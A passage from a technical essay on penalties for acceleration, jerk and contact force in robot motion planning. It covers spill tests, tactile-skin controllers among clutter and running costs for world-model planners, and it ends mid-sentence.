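Penalties on squared acceleration or squared jerk favour smooth motion. To see what they do to a reach, let the hand travel a distance D in time T through free space, starting and ending at rest. Write s = t/T for the fraction of the time that has passed. The motion with the lowest total squared acceleration is

x = D(3s² − 2s³)

Its acceleration is (D/T²)(6 − 12s), and the integral of the square over the whole reach is 12D²/T³. For jerk, the hand must also have zero acceleration at both ends, and the best motion is

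x = D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

with jerk (D/T³)(60 − 360s + 360s²). Squaring and integrating gives 720D²/T⁵. The table adds squared speed for comparison. The motion that minimizes it has constant speed, so the hand starts and stops abruptly.

| Penalty on | Lowest possible total | Effect of doubling T | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared speed | D²/T | divides by 2 | D/T |
| Squared acceleration | 12D²/T³ | divides by 8 | 1.5D/T |
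| Squared jerk | 720D²/T⁵ | divides by 32 | 1.875D/T |

A planner that can choose T therefore saves a great deal by taking longer. In MPC the horizon usually fixes T, and the planner slows down by covering less ground in each plan. Suppose the terminal cost is the squared remaining distance, the weight on squared acceleration is w, and every plan must end at rest. A plan that covers a distance c then costs

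(D − c)² + 12wc²/T³

which is lowest at c = D/(1 + 12w/T³). With T = 1 second and w = 1/12 (in matching units), each plan covers half of the remaining distance.

The large divisors in the table exaggerate how much a slower motion protects a glass in the way. Doubling T removes 97% of the jerk total, but it only halves the peak speed and therefore, by the spring formula, the force of an impact. For a given distance and time, the smoother motions are also faster in the middle. In a reach of 0.6 m in 1.2 seconds, a hand at constant speed moves at 0.5 m/s, while the minimum-acceleration motion peaks at 0.75 m/s and the minimum-jerk motion at about 0.94 m/s. If the hand hits a fixed object halfway along, with the same mass and stiffness as before, the peak forces are about 71, 106 and 133 newtons. A designer who adds a jerk penalty and keeps the task's time limit may therefore make a mid-reach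 collision worse.

These penalties don't steer the hand around objects either. The total squared acceleration is the sum of separate totals for the three directions of space, so it is lowest when the hand doesn't move at right angles to the line from start to goal. The same is true for jerk. The best path is therefore a straight line for any T, whether or not the glass stands on it. If the penalty applies to joint angles, the path is straight in joint coordinates and usually curved in the room, but the glass doesn't affect the curve.

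Swerving to pass the halfway point at a distance h to one side adds at least 192h²/T³ to the total squared acceleration. For the same 0.6 m reach, a 10 cm swerve raises the total from 2.5 to about 3.6, a 44% increase. Taking 13% longer would bring it back to 2.5. If another part of the planning problem favors avoiding the glass, the planner can take that extra time when it is available. When it isn't, a heavier smoothness penalty more strongly favors going straight through.

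A collision suddenly decelerates the arm, so an acceleration or jerk penalty can count it, but only if the model predicts the impact and the planner computes acceleration from the predicted motion. A planner that computes acceleration from the commands will miss the jolt. The size of the penalty also depends on how much the object slows the arm. The 71-newton impact with a fixed object decelerates a 2 kg effective mass at about 35 m/s², and the 26-newton impact with the free-standing glass decelerates it at about 13 m/s². Hitting a paper cup would add very little to the penalty, even if the cup were full of coffee.

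### Carrying open containers and fragile objects

Acceleration has a more direct effect on things the robot is holding. When a level cup accelerates steadily sideways at a rate a, the liquid's surface settles at an angle of arctan(a/g), where g is gravitational acceleration, about 9.8 m/s². An acceleration of 2.6 m/s² tilts the surface by 15 degrees, and 9.8 m/s² tilts it by 45 degrees. Sloshing can briefly push the liquid higher. Penalizing acceleration should therefore reduce spills, and limiting jerk should help by making the tilt change more gradually.

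Ichnowski, Avigal and colleagues (2021), in *GOMP-FIT*, tested this on an industrial arm that carried a cup over a barrier. Their planner works out the whole motion in advance, so it isn't MPC, and it uses hard limits where a running cost would use a weight. The physics of spilling is the same. The researchers tilted the cup to 45, 30, 20 or 15 degrees and filled it with as many beads as would stay in, then levelled it and had the robot carry it along three routes. They compared GOMP-FIT with a fast planner that ignored the contents and with a version of that planner that limited and minimized jerk. They also slowed both of these to the same duration as GOMP-FIT. The table gives the share of the beads' mass that the robot spilled, with a column for each tilt that the contents could tolerate:

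| Planner | 45° tilt | 30° tilt | 20° tilt | 15° tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89.7% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Fast, slowed | 84.5% | 47.0% | 39.4% | 41.2% |
| Jerk-limited | 46.4% | 48.0% | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| Jerk-limited, slowed | 37.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GOMP-FIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Limiting jerk roughly halved the loss at full speed, but about half the beads still spilled. Extra time helped in some cases, but the slowed, jerk-limited planner spilled every bead at the three tighter tolerances. Ichnowski and colleagues attribute some of this to the arm taking a longer path to fill the available time. A planner that only has to use up the time may wander or tip the cup, because nothing in its objective depends on the contents.

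GOMP-FIT limits the angle between the cup's axis and the combined effect of gravity and acceleration at the gripper. The arm can then accelerate hard as long as it tilts the cup to keep that angle within the limit. GOMP-FIT spilled nothing, and its motions took 0% to 50% longer than the fast planner's, depending on the barrier and the tolerance.

A penalty on joint acceleration is not enough to protect the contents of a cup the robot is carrying. If a joint turns at a constant 2 radians per second with the cup 0.8 m from its axis, the joint's acceleration is zero, but the cup accelerates towards the axis at 2² × 0.8 = 3.2 m/s². That is enough to tilt a liquid surface by about 18 degrees. To protect the contents, the planner has to calculate the acceleration at the cup and use the cup's orientation, but it doesn't have to identify anything else in the room.

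The researchers tested a limit for fragile cargo in a similar way, capping acceleration at the gripper at twice that of gravity. A sensor in the gripper measured how far the acceleration exceeded the cap, and they summed the excess over time. The total was 255.3 for the fast planner, 61.1 for the jerk-limited one and 18.3 for GOMP-FIT with the cap. Limiting jerk therefore removed about three-quarters of the excess, even without the cap. The cargo was a camera, and the test didn't measure breakage. An acceleration that is harmless to a tin of beans may break a meringue, so someone still has to choose the cap for each object.

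GOMP-FIT also carried a filled wineglass over a barrier without spilling any wine. The researchers did not try the other planners with wine because of the likely damage and stains. The acceleration limits kept the wine in the glass, while a separate collision constraint, using the barrier's geometry, kept the arm clear of the barrier.

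## Limiting contact force

A limit on contact force relies on touch, unlike a collision constraint, so a robot can use one inside a bush or at the back of a dark cupboard. *Manipulation in Clutter with Whole-Arm Tactile Sensing* (Jain, Killpack and colleagues, 2013) describes such a controller. It is the slower, one-step controller that Killpack and Kemp later improved by adding a velocity limit.

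The researchers assume that, for a given robot and environment, there is some force below which contact is benign and carries no penalty. A moderate push is unlikely to harm a bush, and they argue that even glassware on a shelf can tolerate light contact. Allowing contact is also practical, because in dense clutter there may be no contact-free path to the goal, and an arm that keeps a safety margin around everything gives up much of its reach. The controller therefore lets the arm press freely up to a threshold and tries to stop it from pressing harder.

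### A one-step controller with a sense of touch

Each joint of the arm behaves like a soft spring attached to a set-point, which is the angle the joint would settle at if nothing were in the way. If an object blocks the arm, the joint lags behind its set-point, and the further the set-point moves ahead, the harder the arm presses. The MPC layer moves the set-points 50 to 100 times a second. A skin of small pressure sensors, called taxels (short for "tactile pixels"), measures contact along the arm. At each time step:

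1. The skin reports where the arm is touching something and how hard.
2. The controller builds a new model in which every contact is a spring that pushes straight back against the arm's surface. The model ignores momentum and friction.
3. The controller solves a quadratic program, an optimization problem with squared costs and linear limits that a computer can solve quickly. The solution is the change in set-points that should bring the hand closest to a point a short way along the straight line to the goal, within limits on the predicted forces.
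4. The arm makes that change, and the cycle starts again.

For a contact with current force f, the predicted increase Δf must satisfy

Δf ≤ min(f_rate, f_free − f)

Here f_free is the threshold below which contact force adds no penalty to the objective, and f_rate caps the change in force in one step. The objective also contains a small penalty on sudden changes in joint torque.

In a one-dimensional example of the spring model, with invented numbers, the arm's own spring has a stiffness of 200 N/m and the contact has a stiffness of 800 N/m. Moving the set-point forward by 1 cm moves the hand by 200/(200 + 800) of that distance, or 2 mm, and adds 800 × 0.002 = 1.6 newtons of contact force. If the arm already presses with 3 newtons and the threshold is 5, the set-point may advance by 1.25 cm. Against a soft leaf with a stiffness of 50 N/m, it could advance by 5 cm before adding the same 2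 newtons.

The stiffness estimate therefore matters. If the controller used a leaf's stiffness but the arm touched the stiffer object, the force would rise by 8 newtons instead of 2, unless the cap on the rate of change prevented it. Jain and colleagues used high stiffness estimates to be cautious. In two trials with a pillow, the arm reached its goal faster when the controller estimated the stiffness from the contact.

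If the actual force exceeds the threshold anyway, the controller replaces the limit at that contact with a constraint that prevents any further predicted increase in force and a squared penalty that favors reducing it. If the force exceeds a second, higher safety threshold, the controller aborts the reach.

With a horizon of one step, every state the arm passes through is the last state of some plan. A limit on the force at the end of each plan therefore applies at every state along the route.

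### Results among cylinders and leaves

The largest test simulated a three-joint arm reaching into a flat workspace with up to 20 fixed and 20 movable cylinders. The researchers ran 2,420 trials with a free-force threshold of 5 newtons and a safety threshold of 100 newtons. The baseline controller moved an arm with the same soft joints straight toward the goal and used the skin only to decide when to stop.

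| | Force-limited, one reach | Force-limited, up to six reaches | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached | 78.6% | 91.1% | 30.5% |
| Average maximum force | 13.3 N | 20.1 N | 72.0 N |
| Average contact force | 5.9 N | 3.76 N | 28.6 N |

A motion planner with a full map, which ignored the movable cylinders, found a route in 98.2% of the trials. In successful trials the arm moved at similar speeds with the force limit (0.043 m/s) and without it (0.049 m/s), so slower motion doesn't explain much of the difference in force. Soft joints don't explain it either, since both controllers had them. The average maximum force of 13.3 newtons is still well above the 5-newton threshold, which is unsurprising for a model that leaves out momentum. Allowing retries raised the average maximum to 20.1 newtons, probably because more reaches gave more chances for a hard contact.

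The researchers also tested a real arm with skin on its forearm, which reached into plastic leaves that hid blocks of wood. Each controller made 20 attempts, four at each of five goals. The force-limited controller reached three of the goals and never exceeded the safety threshold, now set to 15 newtons. The baseline reached one goal and exceeded the threshold in 19 of its 20 attempts. The maximum force averaged 5.5 newtons for the force-limited controller and 14.5 for the baseline, whose average would presumably have been higher if the robot had not stopped at about 15 newtons.

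In a third test, a real arm reached between posts that had force sensors in their bases. The force-limited controller reached all five goals, with an average maximum force of 5.6 newtons, and the baseline reached three of five, with an average maximum of 17.7 newtons. The success rates are not a fair comparison, because the baseline started only from positions where the force-limited controller had already succeeded.

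The threshold also works as an adjustable setting. In 100 simulated trials at each of five thresholds, the median contact force rose almost linearly with the threshold (the correlation was at least 0.998), so a designer can predict how hard the arm will press. This also implies that the arm uses more force when the extra force isn't penalized, as expected of a controller with no reason to use less.

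These experiments are good evidence that touch feedback lowers contact forces, but they provide less evidence about damage. Jain and colleagues report that neither the real robot nor its surroundings were damaged, but the surroundings were plastic leaves, padded posts and a cinder block.

### Pushing things for free

In the simulation, a movable cylinder standing on its own slides once the push exceeds about 2 newtons. The arm could press with up to 5 newtons without penalty, so the limit allowed it to push any free-standing movable cylinder any distance. This is an inference from the two parameters, because the paper's results do not report how far the cylinders moved.

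The spring model shows why the limit would not interrupt such a push. Suppose the arm presses a cylinder with 2 newtons and the controller predicts that another step will raise the force to 3. The arm takes the step, the cylinder slides, and the force stays at about 2. The controller then models a new spring at the cylinder's new position, again with 3 newtons of allowance, and continues. It keeps no record of where the cylinder started. The limit matters only if the cylinder jams or pushes others ahead of it. Pushing two in a row would take about 4 newtons, which is still below the limit, but pushing three would take about 6, which is above it.

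Jain and colleagues count the ability to push objects aside as an advantage of the approach, and for a robot searching through rubble it is one. But their force results don't show whether the force-limited controller disturbed the cylinders less than the baseline did. The baseline pressed much harder, but it also failed more often, and an arm that gets stuck early may move fewer things than one that pushes through to its goal.

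*A Robotic System for Reaching in Dense Clutter*, by Bhattacharjee, Grice and colleagues, describes a later experiment on a real robot, which combined a force-regulating controller with a map of past contacts. The robot reached its target among artificial trunks and leaves in 16 of 21 attempts. It clearly moved some of the foliage, because the researchers had to put displaced pieces back after each attempt to keep the test consistent. But the results again don't show how much the robot disturbed the foliage.

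Their map also shows that a contact cost can have little to do with harm. The system classified each contact as leaf or trunk from how the force changed over time, and assigned a cost of 50 to leaves and 100 to trunks. These costs represent how hard it is for the arm to get through. Leaves have the lower cost because they give way, but objects that give way are also easier to displace.

A contact force that is harmless to a bush can tip over a drinking glass. Suppose the glass weighs 0.3 kg, has a base 6 cm across and stands on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.3 (invented but plausible numbers). It slides at 0.3 × 0.3 × 9.8 ≈ 0.9 newtons. If the arm pushes it 14 cm above the table, it begins to tip at 0.3 × 9.8 × 0.03/0.14 ≈ 0.6 newtons, before it slides. A threshold of 5 newtons is about eight times too high to keep this glass upright. Some force may still be harmless to the glass,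 but it is much smaller than for a bush, and a single threshold for the whole scene has to suit both.

The controller can use different thresholds in different places. In one trial, the researchers marked a cylindrical region as "fragile" and set its threshold to 2 newtons, while contacts elsewhere kept the usual 5. The recorded forces were lower inside the region. One trial isn't enough to show how reliable this is, but it suggests a practical compromise between a generic penalty and an object-level cost. Someone has to mark the region, though the controller needs no model of what is in it. Even 2 newtons would be too much for the glass described above.

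### Peak force, total force and pressure

Limiting force can mean several things, which protect against different kinds of harm. A limit on peak force suits brittle things, which tend to break when the force at one spot gets too high, even briefly. Whether a cupboard tips over depends on the combined push of all the contacts. Summing force over time, as in the earlier example of the arm pressing on a cup, penalizes long contact. Mechanical work, the force multiplied by the distance the contact moves in the direction of the force, is the closest of these simple measures to how far the arm has pushed something.

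The table compares three invented contacts. In the first, the arm raps a tiled wall with one taxel at 20 newtons for 0.05 seconds. In the second, the forearm leans on a closed cupboard door for 10 seconds, with ten taxels at 4 newtons each. In the third, one taxel pushes a cup half a metre across a table at 2 newtons over 10 seconds.

| Contact | Peak per taxel | Total at one moment | Summed over time | Work |
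|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapping the wall | 20 N | 20 N | 1 N·s | about 0 |
| Leaning on the door | 4 N | 40 N | 400 N·s | about 0 |
| Pushing the cup | 2 N | 2 N | 20 N·s | 1 J |

A limit of 5 newtons per taxel would forbid only the rap, and a limit of 30 newtons on the total would forbid only the lean. Summing over time penalizes the push, but the planner could reduce the penalty by moving faster. Pushing the cup the same distance ten times faster would reduce the sum from 20 to about 2, while the work would still be about 1 joule. A robot can estimate work from its own skin and joint readings, so a designer could penalize work without identifying the cup. However, a paper cup that slides at 0.1 newtons would add only 0.05 joules over the same distance.

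Opposing forces can also cancel in a total. If the forearm is wedged between two glasses and presses on each with 4 newtons, the net force on the arm is zero. A designer who wants to protect the glasses has to add up the magnitudes of the forces instead of taking their vector sum.

Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on. Jain and colleagues point out that a large force concentrated on a small branch is more likely to do damage than the same force spread over tall grass. A limit per taxel works as a rough limit on pressure, because 20 newtons spread evenly over five taxels reads as 4 newtons on each. But the skin can't measure how force is distributed within a taxel. Each taxel on the real skin was 9 mm by 9 mm, so 5 newtons spread evenly over one comes to about 62 kilopascals. If a corner applied the same 5 newtons over 1 square millimetre, the pressure there would be 81 times as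 high, but the taxel would give the same reading.

This makes it risky to carry a threshold from one robot to another. Even within the 2013 experiments, the 5-newton threshold applied to different measurements. In the simulation it applied to the force on each centimetre of arm, and in the test with the posts it applied to the total force between one link of the arm and one post. In the foliage it applied to each taxel on the forearm, while a sensor in the wrist gave a single combined reading for everything beyond the forearm.

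### Predicting forces with a partly learned model

Later controllers also use a force threshold, but in different ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a weighted penalty on predicted force above the threshold. *Easing Reliance on Collision-free Planning with Contact-aware Control* keeps the hard limit. Its controller solves a quadratic program to follow a given path as closely as the force limits allow, and it continues through unexpected collisions.

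In 2026, Madan, Xie and colleagues, in *TACTIC*, brought force costs into a planner with a learned world model. TACTIC is meant for tasks in which the robot uses its whole arm, such as turning over a patient in bed. It encodes camera images, depth, touch readings and joint angles, along with an image that shows which parts of the arm are near or touching something. The planner uses path-integral control, as described earlier, and adds up three costs at every predicted step:

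J = Σ (w_kin c_kin + w_safety c_force + w_goal c_goal)

The first covers the arm's geometry, including joint limits, collisions with itself and, in some tasks, a target position for the hand. The last is the latent distance to the encoding of a goal observation. The force cost is the squared excess over a safe force, averaged over contacts:

c = average of max(0, F̂ − F_safe)²

where F̂ is the predicted force. A force 1 newton over the limit adds 1 to the sum before averaging, a force 3 newtons over adds 9, and anything below the limit adds nothing. TACTIC therefore keeps the assumption that low forces are benign. As a weighted penalty, the cost trades force above the limit against progress toward the goal.

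The planner predicts contact force with a spring model much like the one from 2013, because direct force predictions from the learned part of the model become noisy further ahead. For an existing contact, the planner starts from the measured force and calculates how much further the arm would press in. For a new contact, the learned part predicts which sensors will touch something and when, and the spring calculation starts from there.

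For existing contacts, the planner divides the total cost by the number of contacts at that moment, so gentle contacts lower the cost of a hard one, which a designer might not intend. A single contact that is 3 newtons over the limit has a cost of 9, but if nine gentle contacts accompany it, the cost drops to 0.9, even though the hard contact is no less harmful. Taking the sum, or the largest excess, would avoid this.

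Ordinary random sampling rarely produces motions that relieve a contact, so TACTIC also samples with more variation in the directions that change the force at current contacts. If a measured force is at or above the safe limit, the planner corrects every candidate motion so that its commands don't press further into that contact.

In a simulated maze of cylinders, where the arm usually had to touch something to get through, the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and also compared it with two other learning methods, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The last column gives the average number of time steps with an unsafe force:

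| Version | Goals reached | Unsafe time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full TACTIC | 87.2% | 39.0 |
| No touch readings | 72.1% | 55.1 |
| No touch readings or proximity image | 63.5% | 84.4 |
| Ordinary sampling | not reported | 111.9 |
| Learned model only | 64.1% | 108.3 |
| Arm geometry only | 43.6% | 79.9 |
| DreamerV3 | 75.9% | 82.4 |
| TD-MPC2 | 65.1% | 93.9 |

The version with ordinary sampling had the same model and force cost as the full system, but it spent nearly three times as many steps above the safe force. Ordinary sampling probably found fewer gentle plans for the force cost to favor. None of these comparisons removes the force cost, so they don't show how much it contributes. The results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 55.9 around the full system's average of 39.0.

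On a real arm, Madan and colleagues compared TACTIC with an expert who operated the arm remotely and with a policy that imitates demonstrations. The robot had to turn a 21 kg manikin onto its side, reposition its legs, or reach through a maze with moving cylinders. Each cell gives the successes, then the average number of unsafe time steps:

| Task | Expert | Imitation | TACTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
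| Turning the manikin | 20 of 20; 141.2 | 3 of 20; 150.5 | 12 of 20; 104.3 |
| Moving its legs | 20 of 20; 50.5 | 5 of 20; 61.4 | 14 of 20; 38.0 |
| Maze | 5 of 5; 97.3 | 2 of 5; 0 | 3 of 5; 70.3 |

TACTIC had fewer unsafe steps than the expert in all three tasks, but it failed more often and took about twice as long when it succeeded. In the maze, the imitation policy had no unsafe steps because it usually brought the arm in from above instead of passing between the cylinders. Taking a different route can prevent more contact than careful control on the original one, though such a route may not exist, for example in dense foliage.

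Unsafe time steps are also a limited measure of harm. They show that the force was too high, but not by how much, and they don't include light pushes. Two of the tasks were meant to move the manikin, so its displacement in those tasks was not a side effect. The researchers did not measure whether the arm shifted anything else. TACTIC would probably not register contact with the glass from the earlier example, because it ignores readings below 2 newtons when it identifies contacts, and the glass tips at about 0.6 newtons.

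### Contact where there is no sensor

The 2013 controller models a contact as a spring and limits its force only where the skin detects it. If an upper arm without skin came to rest against a shelf, the controller would predict free movement and keep advancing the shoulder's set-points while the arm stayed still. One of the real robot's shoulder joints had a stiffness of 20 N·m per radian, so a set-point 0.5 radians ahead of the joint would produce 10 N·m, or 50 newtons at a point on the upper arm 0.2 m from the joint. At that contact, the force-limited controller would behave much like the baseline. Jain and colleagues avoided contact on the elbow and upper arm in the foliage trials, so the good results apply to reaches in which sensors covered the parts of the robot that made contact.

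Covering a whole arm with touch sensors is still difficult. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a sleeve with 24 taxels that covered the forearm and the hand end of the arm. TACTIC's real arm had 22 sensor pads, each about 5 cm square, spread over the wrist, forearm and upper arm, with gaps between them. Its planner can use the cameras to anticipate contact in a gap, but it calculates force only at the pads. Madan and colleagues state that the system offers no formal safety guarantee.

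Torque sensors in the joints can provide some of the information the skin misses, and a cap on how far a set-point may move ahead of its joint's position would limit the force even at an undetected contact. However, joint torques can be ambiguous. Jain and colleagues give two examples: an arm wedged between two objects whose forces cancel out, and a sharp point that produces the same torques as a broad surface.

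The skins in these experiments also measure only the force that presses straight into them. If the forearm presses down on a tablecloth with 4 newtons while moving sideways, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, it can pull the cloth with up to 2 newtons that the skin doesn't measure. That might be enough to move the cloth and a light glass standing on it.

In the example of the arm and the mug, the mug may well touch the glass first, and it has no tactile skin. A force sensor in the wrist can detect that contact after allowing for the mug's weight and acceleration. But the sensor measures only the combined force on everything beyond the wrist, so the planner would need other information to determine whether the mug is pressing on the glass or on the table where it belongs.

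## Adding running costs to a planner that works from a goal image

TACTIC penalizes force at every predicted step, which is unusual for a planner with a learned world model. Many goal-image planners from 2026 still score only the last predicted state. To make one of them carry the mug gently past the glass, a designer has to choose a running cost and work out how to compute it from the planner's predictions.

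### What current planners score

Much of the recent work builds on LeWorldModel (LeWM) (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026). LeWM is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so it learns to predict the encoding of the next image without reconstructing the image. Its planner uses CEM to minimize the latent distance to the goal at the end of the plan. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) and *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) change how the world model learns but keep a terminal cost. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) replaces the latent distance with other measures of distance to the goal, but also applies them only to the last predicted state.

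Researchers usually test these planners on the same few simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), moving a cube with a gripper, reaching with a two-joint arm, and moving an agent between two rooms. The goal is typically 25 steps ahead, and the planner has 50 steps to reach it. These scenes contain little that a robot could disturb by accident, so leaving out a running cost does not lower a planner's score.

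A few planners depart from this pattern, but not in ways that would protect a glass. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) plans on several time scales at once and adds up the latent distance over the final scoring steps of each plan. On two tasks it also penalizes low-level actions that don't match the higher-level plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used models that Terver and colleagues released with a study of design choices for such planners. The official cost for those models is also terminal, but it includes a second term, weighted at 0.1, for the robot's own final state.

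*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a planner for a real robot arm that scores only the end of a plan but limits the size of every action. An action is a change in the hand's position, orientation and grip, and the planner samples only actions that move the hand by about 13 cm or less. (The paper calls the limit an L1 ball of radius 0.075, which would cap the movement at 7.5 cm. The 13 cm figure fits a limit of 7.5 cm along each axis, since 7.5 × √3 ≈ 13.) The researchers chose the limit because the model had seen few larger movements in training, but it also keeps the hand from moving more than about 13 cm between observations, since the robot takes a new picture after each action. In the training videos, one action spans a quarter of a second, so 13 cm corresponds to about 0.5 m/s. On the robot, a lower-level controller sets the speed, so the planner's limit applies only to distance.

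To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, V-JEPA 2-AC received three goal images in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its target, and the finished scene. Extra goal images are a crude way to control the route with terminal costs alone. An image of the mug held high above the glass would steer the arm over the glass. But whoever takes the image has to know about the glass, and the arm can still hit it while moving from one pictured position to the next.

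### What the planner can charge for

The easiest running costs to add are the usual penalties on the size of each action and on the difference between consecutive actions. They depend only on the candidate actions, which the planner always has, so the world model needs no change.

What these penalties can measure depends on how actions are defined. In V-JEPA 2-AC, an action specifies a displacement of the hand, so dividing that displacement by the duration of the time step gives the hand's commanded speed. Differences between successive actions give its acceleration and jerk. Calculating the elbow's speed requires a model of the arm's geometry. If the actions are motor torques, calculating even the hand's speed requires a model of the arm's dynamics.

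Rescaling can also change the meaning of an action penalty. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average training action from each action and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose the average recorded action moves the hand forward by 2 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A command to stay still then becomes (0 − 2)/1 = −2 and gets a squared penalty of 4, while a command to move forward by 2 cm gets a penalty of 0. The designer has to convert the actions back to physical units before penalizing them.

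Costs on predicted states can miss events that happen between those states, a problem that action penalties avoid. Planners based on LeWM usually predict one state for every five actions. In the cube task of Zhang and colleagues, each action lasts 0.05 seconds, so the predicted states are 0.25 seconds apart. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers 12.5 cm in that time, more than the width of a drinking glass. A toppled glass would still be on its side in the next predicted state, but a brief knock could begin and end between two states.

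To put a running cost on what happens to an object, the planner needs a readout, a formula or small network that converts an encoding into a physical quantity such as the position of the glass. A readout can use information that has almost no effect on the latent distance. Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026) point out in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that an object's position and orientation can have this little effect. Singh measured a similar mismatch for the agent in the two-room task. The latent distance stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart and fell beyond about 120, but a linear readout of the same encodings located the agent with an average error of 1.72 units.

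Other readouts are less precise. On a cube-stacking task, *Supervise What Decides Success* reports median errors of 2.1 to 4.0 cm for the hand's position across four encoders. If the designer wants 3 cm of clearance around the glass, an error of that size could make the planner miss a collision. Training LeWM with the hand's position as an extra target cut the error from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm. The researchers then discarded the readout so that the planner would still work from the goal image alone, but a designer could keep it for a running cost.

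Some quantities may not be readable from the encoding. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) could read a cube's position from LeWM's encoding with a correlation above 0.99, but the correlation for its rotation about the vertical axis was close to zero. This may be partly because a cube looks much the same after a quarter turn. The gripper's rotation was almost as hard to read, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the angle of the T-shaped block in PushT was easy to read. A designer therefore has to check whether each quantity is readable on each task.

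Contact force is harder to read from pictures, because a hand resting against a glass looks the same at 1 newton as at 5. Zhu and colleagues could read a measure of gripper contact with a correlation of about 0.9, but pictures often show whether a gripper is holding a cube, which makes that contact easier to read. For forces elsewhere on the arm, the planner needs touch data or a readout trained on measured forces.

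### A collision cost from predicted positions

Zhu and colleagues also used a readout inside the planning objective. In their task, the planner has to move a ball to a target while other balls bounce around it. A small network, the auxiliary head, learns to read the positions of all the balls from the encoding. During planning, the researchers applied it to every predicted state and minimized

J = ‖ẑ_N − z_g‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_j max(0, 2r − d_{t,j})²

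where r is the radius of a ball, d_{t,j} is the predicted distance at step t between the centres of the controlled ball and ball j, and λ is the weight. Two balls touch when their centres are 2r apart, so the penalty begins when the predicted balls overlap and, like TACTIC's force cost, grows with the square of the excess.

The table compares this objective with the latent distance alone, for models trained on 50,000 episodes. Each cell gives the result without the collision cost, then with it:

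| Other balls | Episodes without a collision | Final distance from target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0%; 99.0% | 4.00; 4.01 | 95.1%; 97.9% |
| 3 | 86.0%; 92.9% | 5.07; 5.35 | 63.6%; 66.2% |
| 5 | 79.8%; 90.6% | 4.87; 5.50 | 63.7%; 65.3% |

With five other balls, the collision cost reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 20.2% to 9.4%, while the controlled ball ended 13% further from its target on average. The comparison changes only the objective, and the planner receives no true positions during planning, so this is good evidence that a running cost on a learned readout can work. It is also an easy case, because the scene is flat, all the objects are round, and one known distance defines a collision. Even so, nearly one episode in ten had a collision. The penalty leaves no safety margin, so a plan has no collision cost even if the model predicts only a narrow miss.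 Replacing 2r with a slightly larger distance would add a margin but probably further reduce accuracy at the target.

The readout worked because the researchers trained the encoder along with it. In the version with one other ball, ordinary LeWM barely encoded the ball that the planner controls. A linear readout of its position reached a correlation of only 0.16, against 0.997 with the extra training. A designer therefore can't assume that a readout added after the encoder is trained will give the glass's position accurately. The extra training also requires position labels, which Zhu and colleagues took from the simulator. They showed that existing detection and tracking software can produce similar labels from video without manual work, but they didn't use those labels in their main experiments.

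A readout for a running cost must also work on predicted encodings, which can differ from the encodings of real images. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two states. With the original LeWM weights, its average error rose from 10.4 steps on real encodings to 18.0 on predicted ones. Training on both kinds reduced the errors to 7.4 and 8.2. The planner still reached only 34% of distant goals with this network, compared with 70% with a linear readout of position. Singh attributes the difference to prediction errors affecting the linear readout less. The result comes from one simple environment, but it suggests trying a linear readout first.

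### Penalizing every change in the encoding

A designer with no labels might be tempted to penalize any change that the world model predicts:

Σ ‖ẑ_{t+1} − ẑ_t‖²

A falling glass changes the picture and may change its encoding, so nobody has to list the objects in the room. Unlike changes in the distance to the goal, these changes don't cancel when summed over the path. However, the arm's own motion also changes the picture, often by more than the glass does. Suppose each step of arm movement adds 10 to the sum and knocking over the glass adds 15 (invented numbers). Going straight through the glass takes 10 steps, for a total of 115, while going around it takes 14 steps, for a total of 140. The penalty is then lower for hitting the glass, and a larger weight widens the gap.

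Appearance also affects the encoding. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) changed only how a scene looked in the cube task, without moving the robot, the cube or the goal. LeWM's planner then ranked different actions highest and failed. It succeeded when the researchers restored the original appearance for the first planning call alone. Their test used the distance to the goal image, but step-to-step change is computed from the same encodings. A steady change in lighting would partly cancel between consecutive predicted states, while a moving shadow or reflection would not. If the designer compares each prediction with a stored picture from the start of the task, a cloud passing the window could affect the ranking of plans.

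This penalty also has no physical unit, so a weight tuned for one world model may be wrong for the next. The scale can be uneven even within a single model. In Singh's measurements, the average latent distance was 15.9 for positions up to 20 units apart and 20.0 for positions 60 to 80 units apart. By those averages, a single move of 70 units would add only about 1.6 times as much to the sum as a move of 10 units, whereas a penalty on squared physical displacement would add 49 times as much. A planner using the latent penalty may therefore favour a few large movements over many small ones, which is the opposite of gentle handling. These are predictions rather than results from a robot, but they make the penalty a poor default.

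### Contacts the model fails to predict

If the model predicts that the hand will pass beside the glass, but the hand will actually hit it, a running cost on predicted contact adds no penalty. The search makes this worse because it looks for plans with a low predicted cost, and failing to predict a contact lowers that cost.

Suppose the planner compares a slow route around the glass with 300 variants of a fast route through it, and the model has a 2% chance of missing the contact in each fast variant, independently of the others. The chance of at least one miss would be 2% with a single fast variant, but with 300 it is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. The planner picks a variant with a missed contact because it appears to be both fast and gentle.

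Jia and colleagues found this kind of error in the goal cost. On Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, they computed the latent distance from the image that the robot actually reached, and it ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time. When they computed it from the model's prediction, the figure was 54%, barely better than tossing a coin. In one case the model predicted that a door would open, and the door stayed half open. They also estimate how large the illusion can be. If the candidates differ little in reality and the prediction errors are independent, with a standard deviation of σ, the winning plan looks better than it is by about

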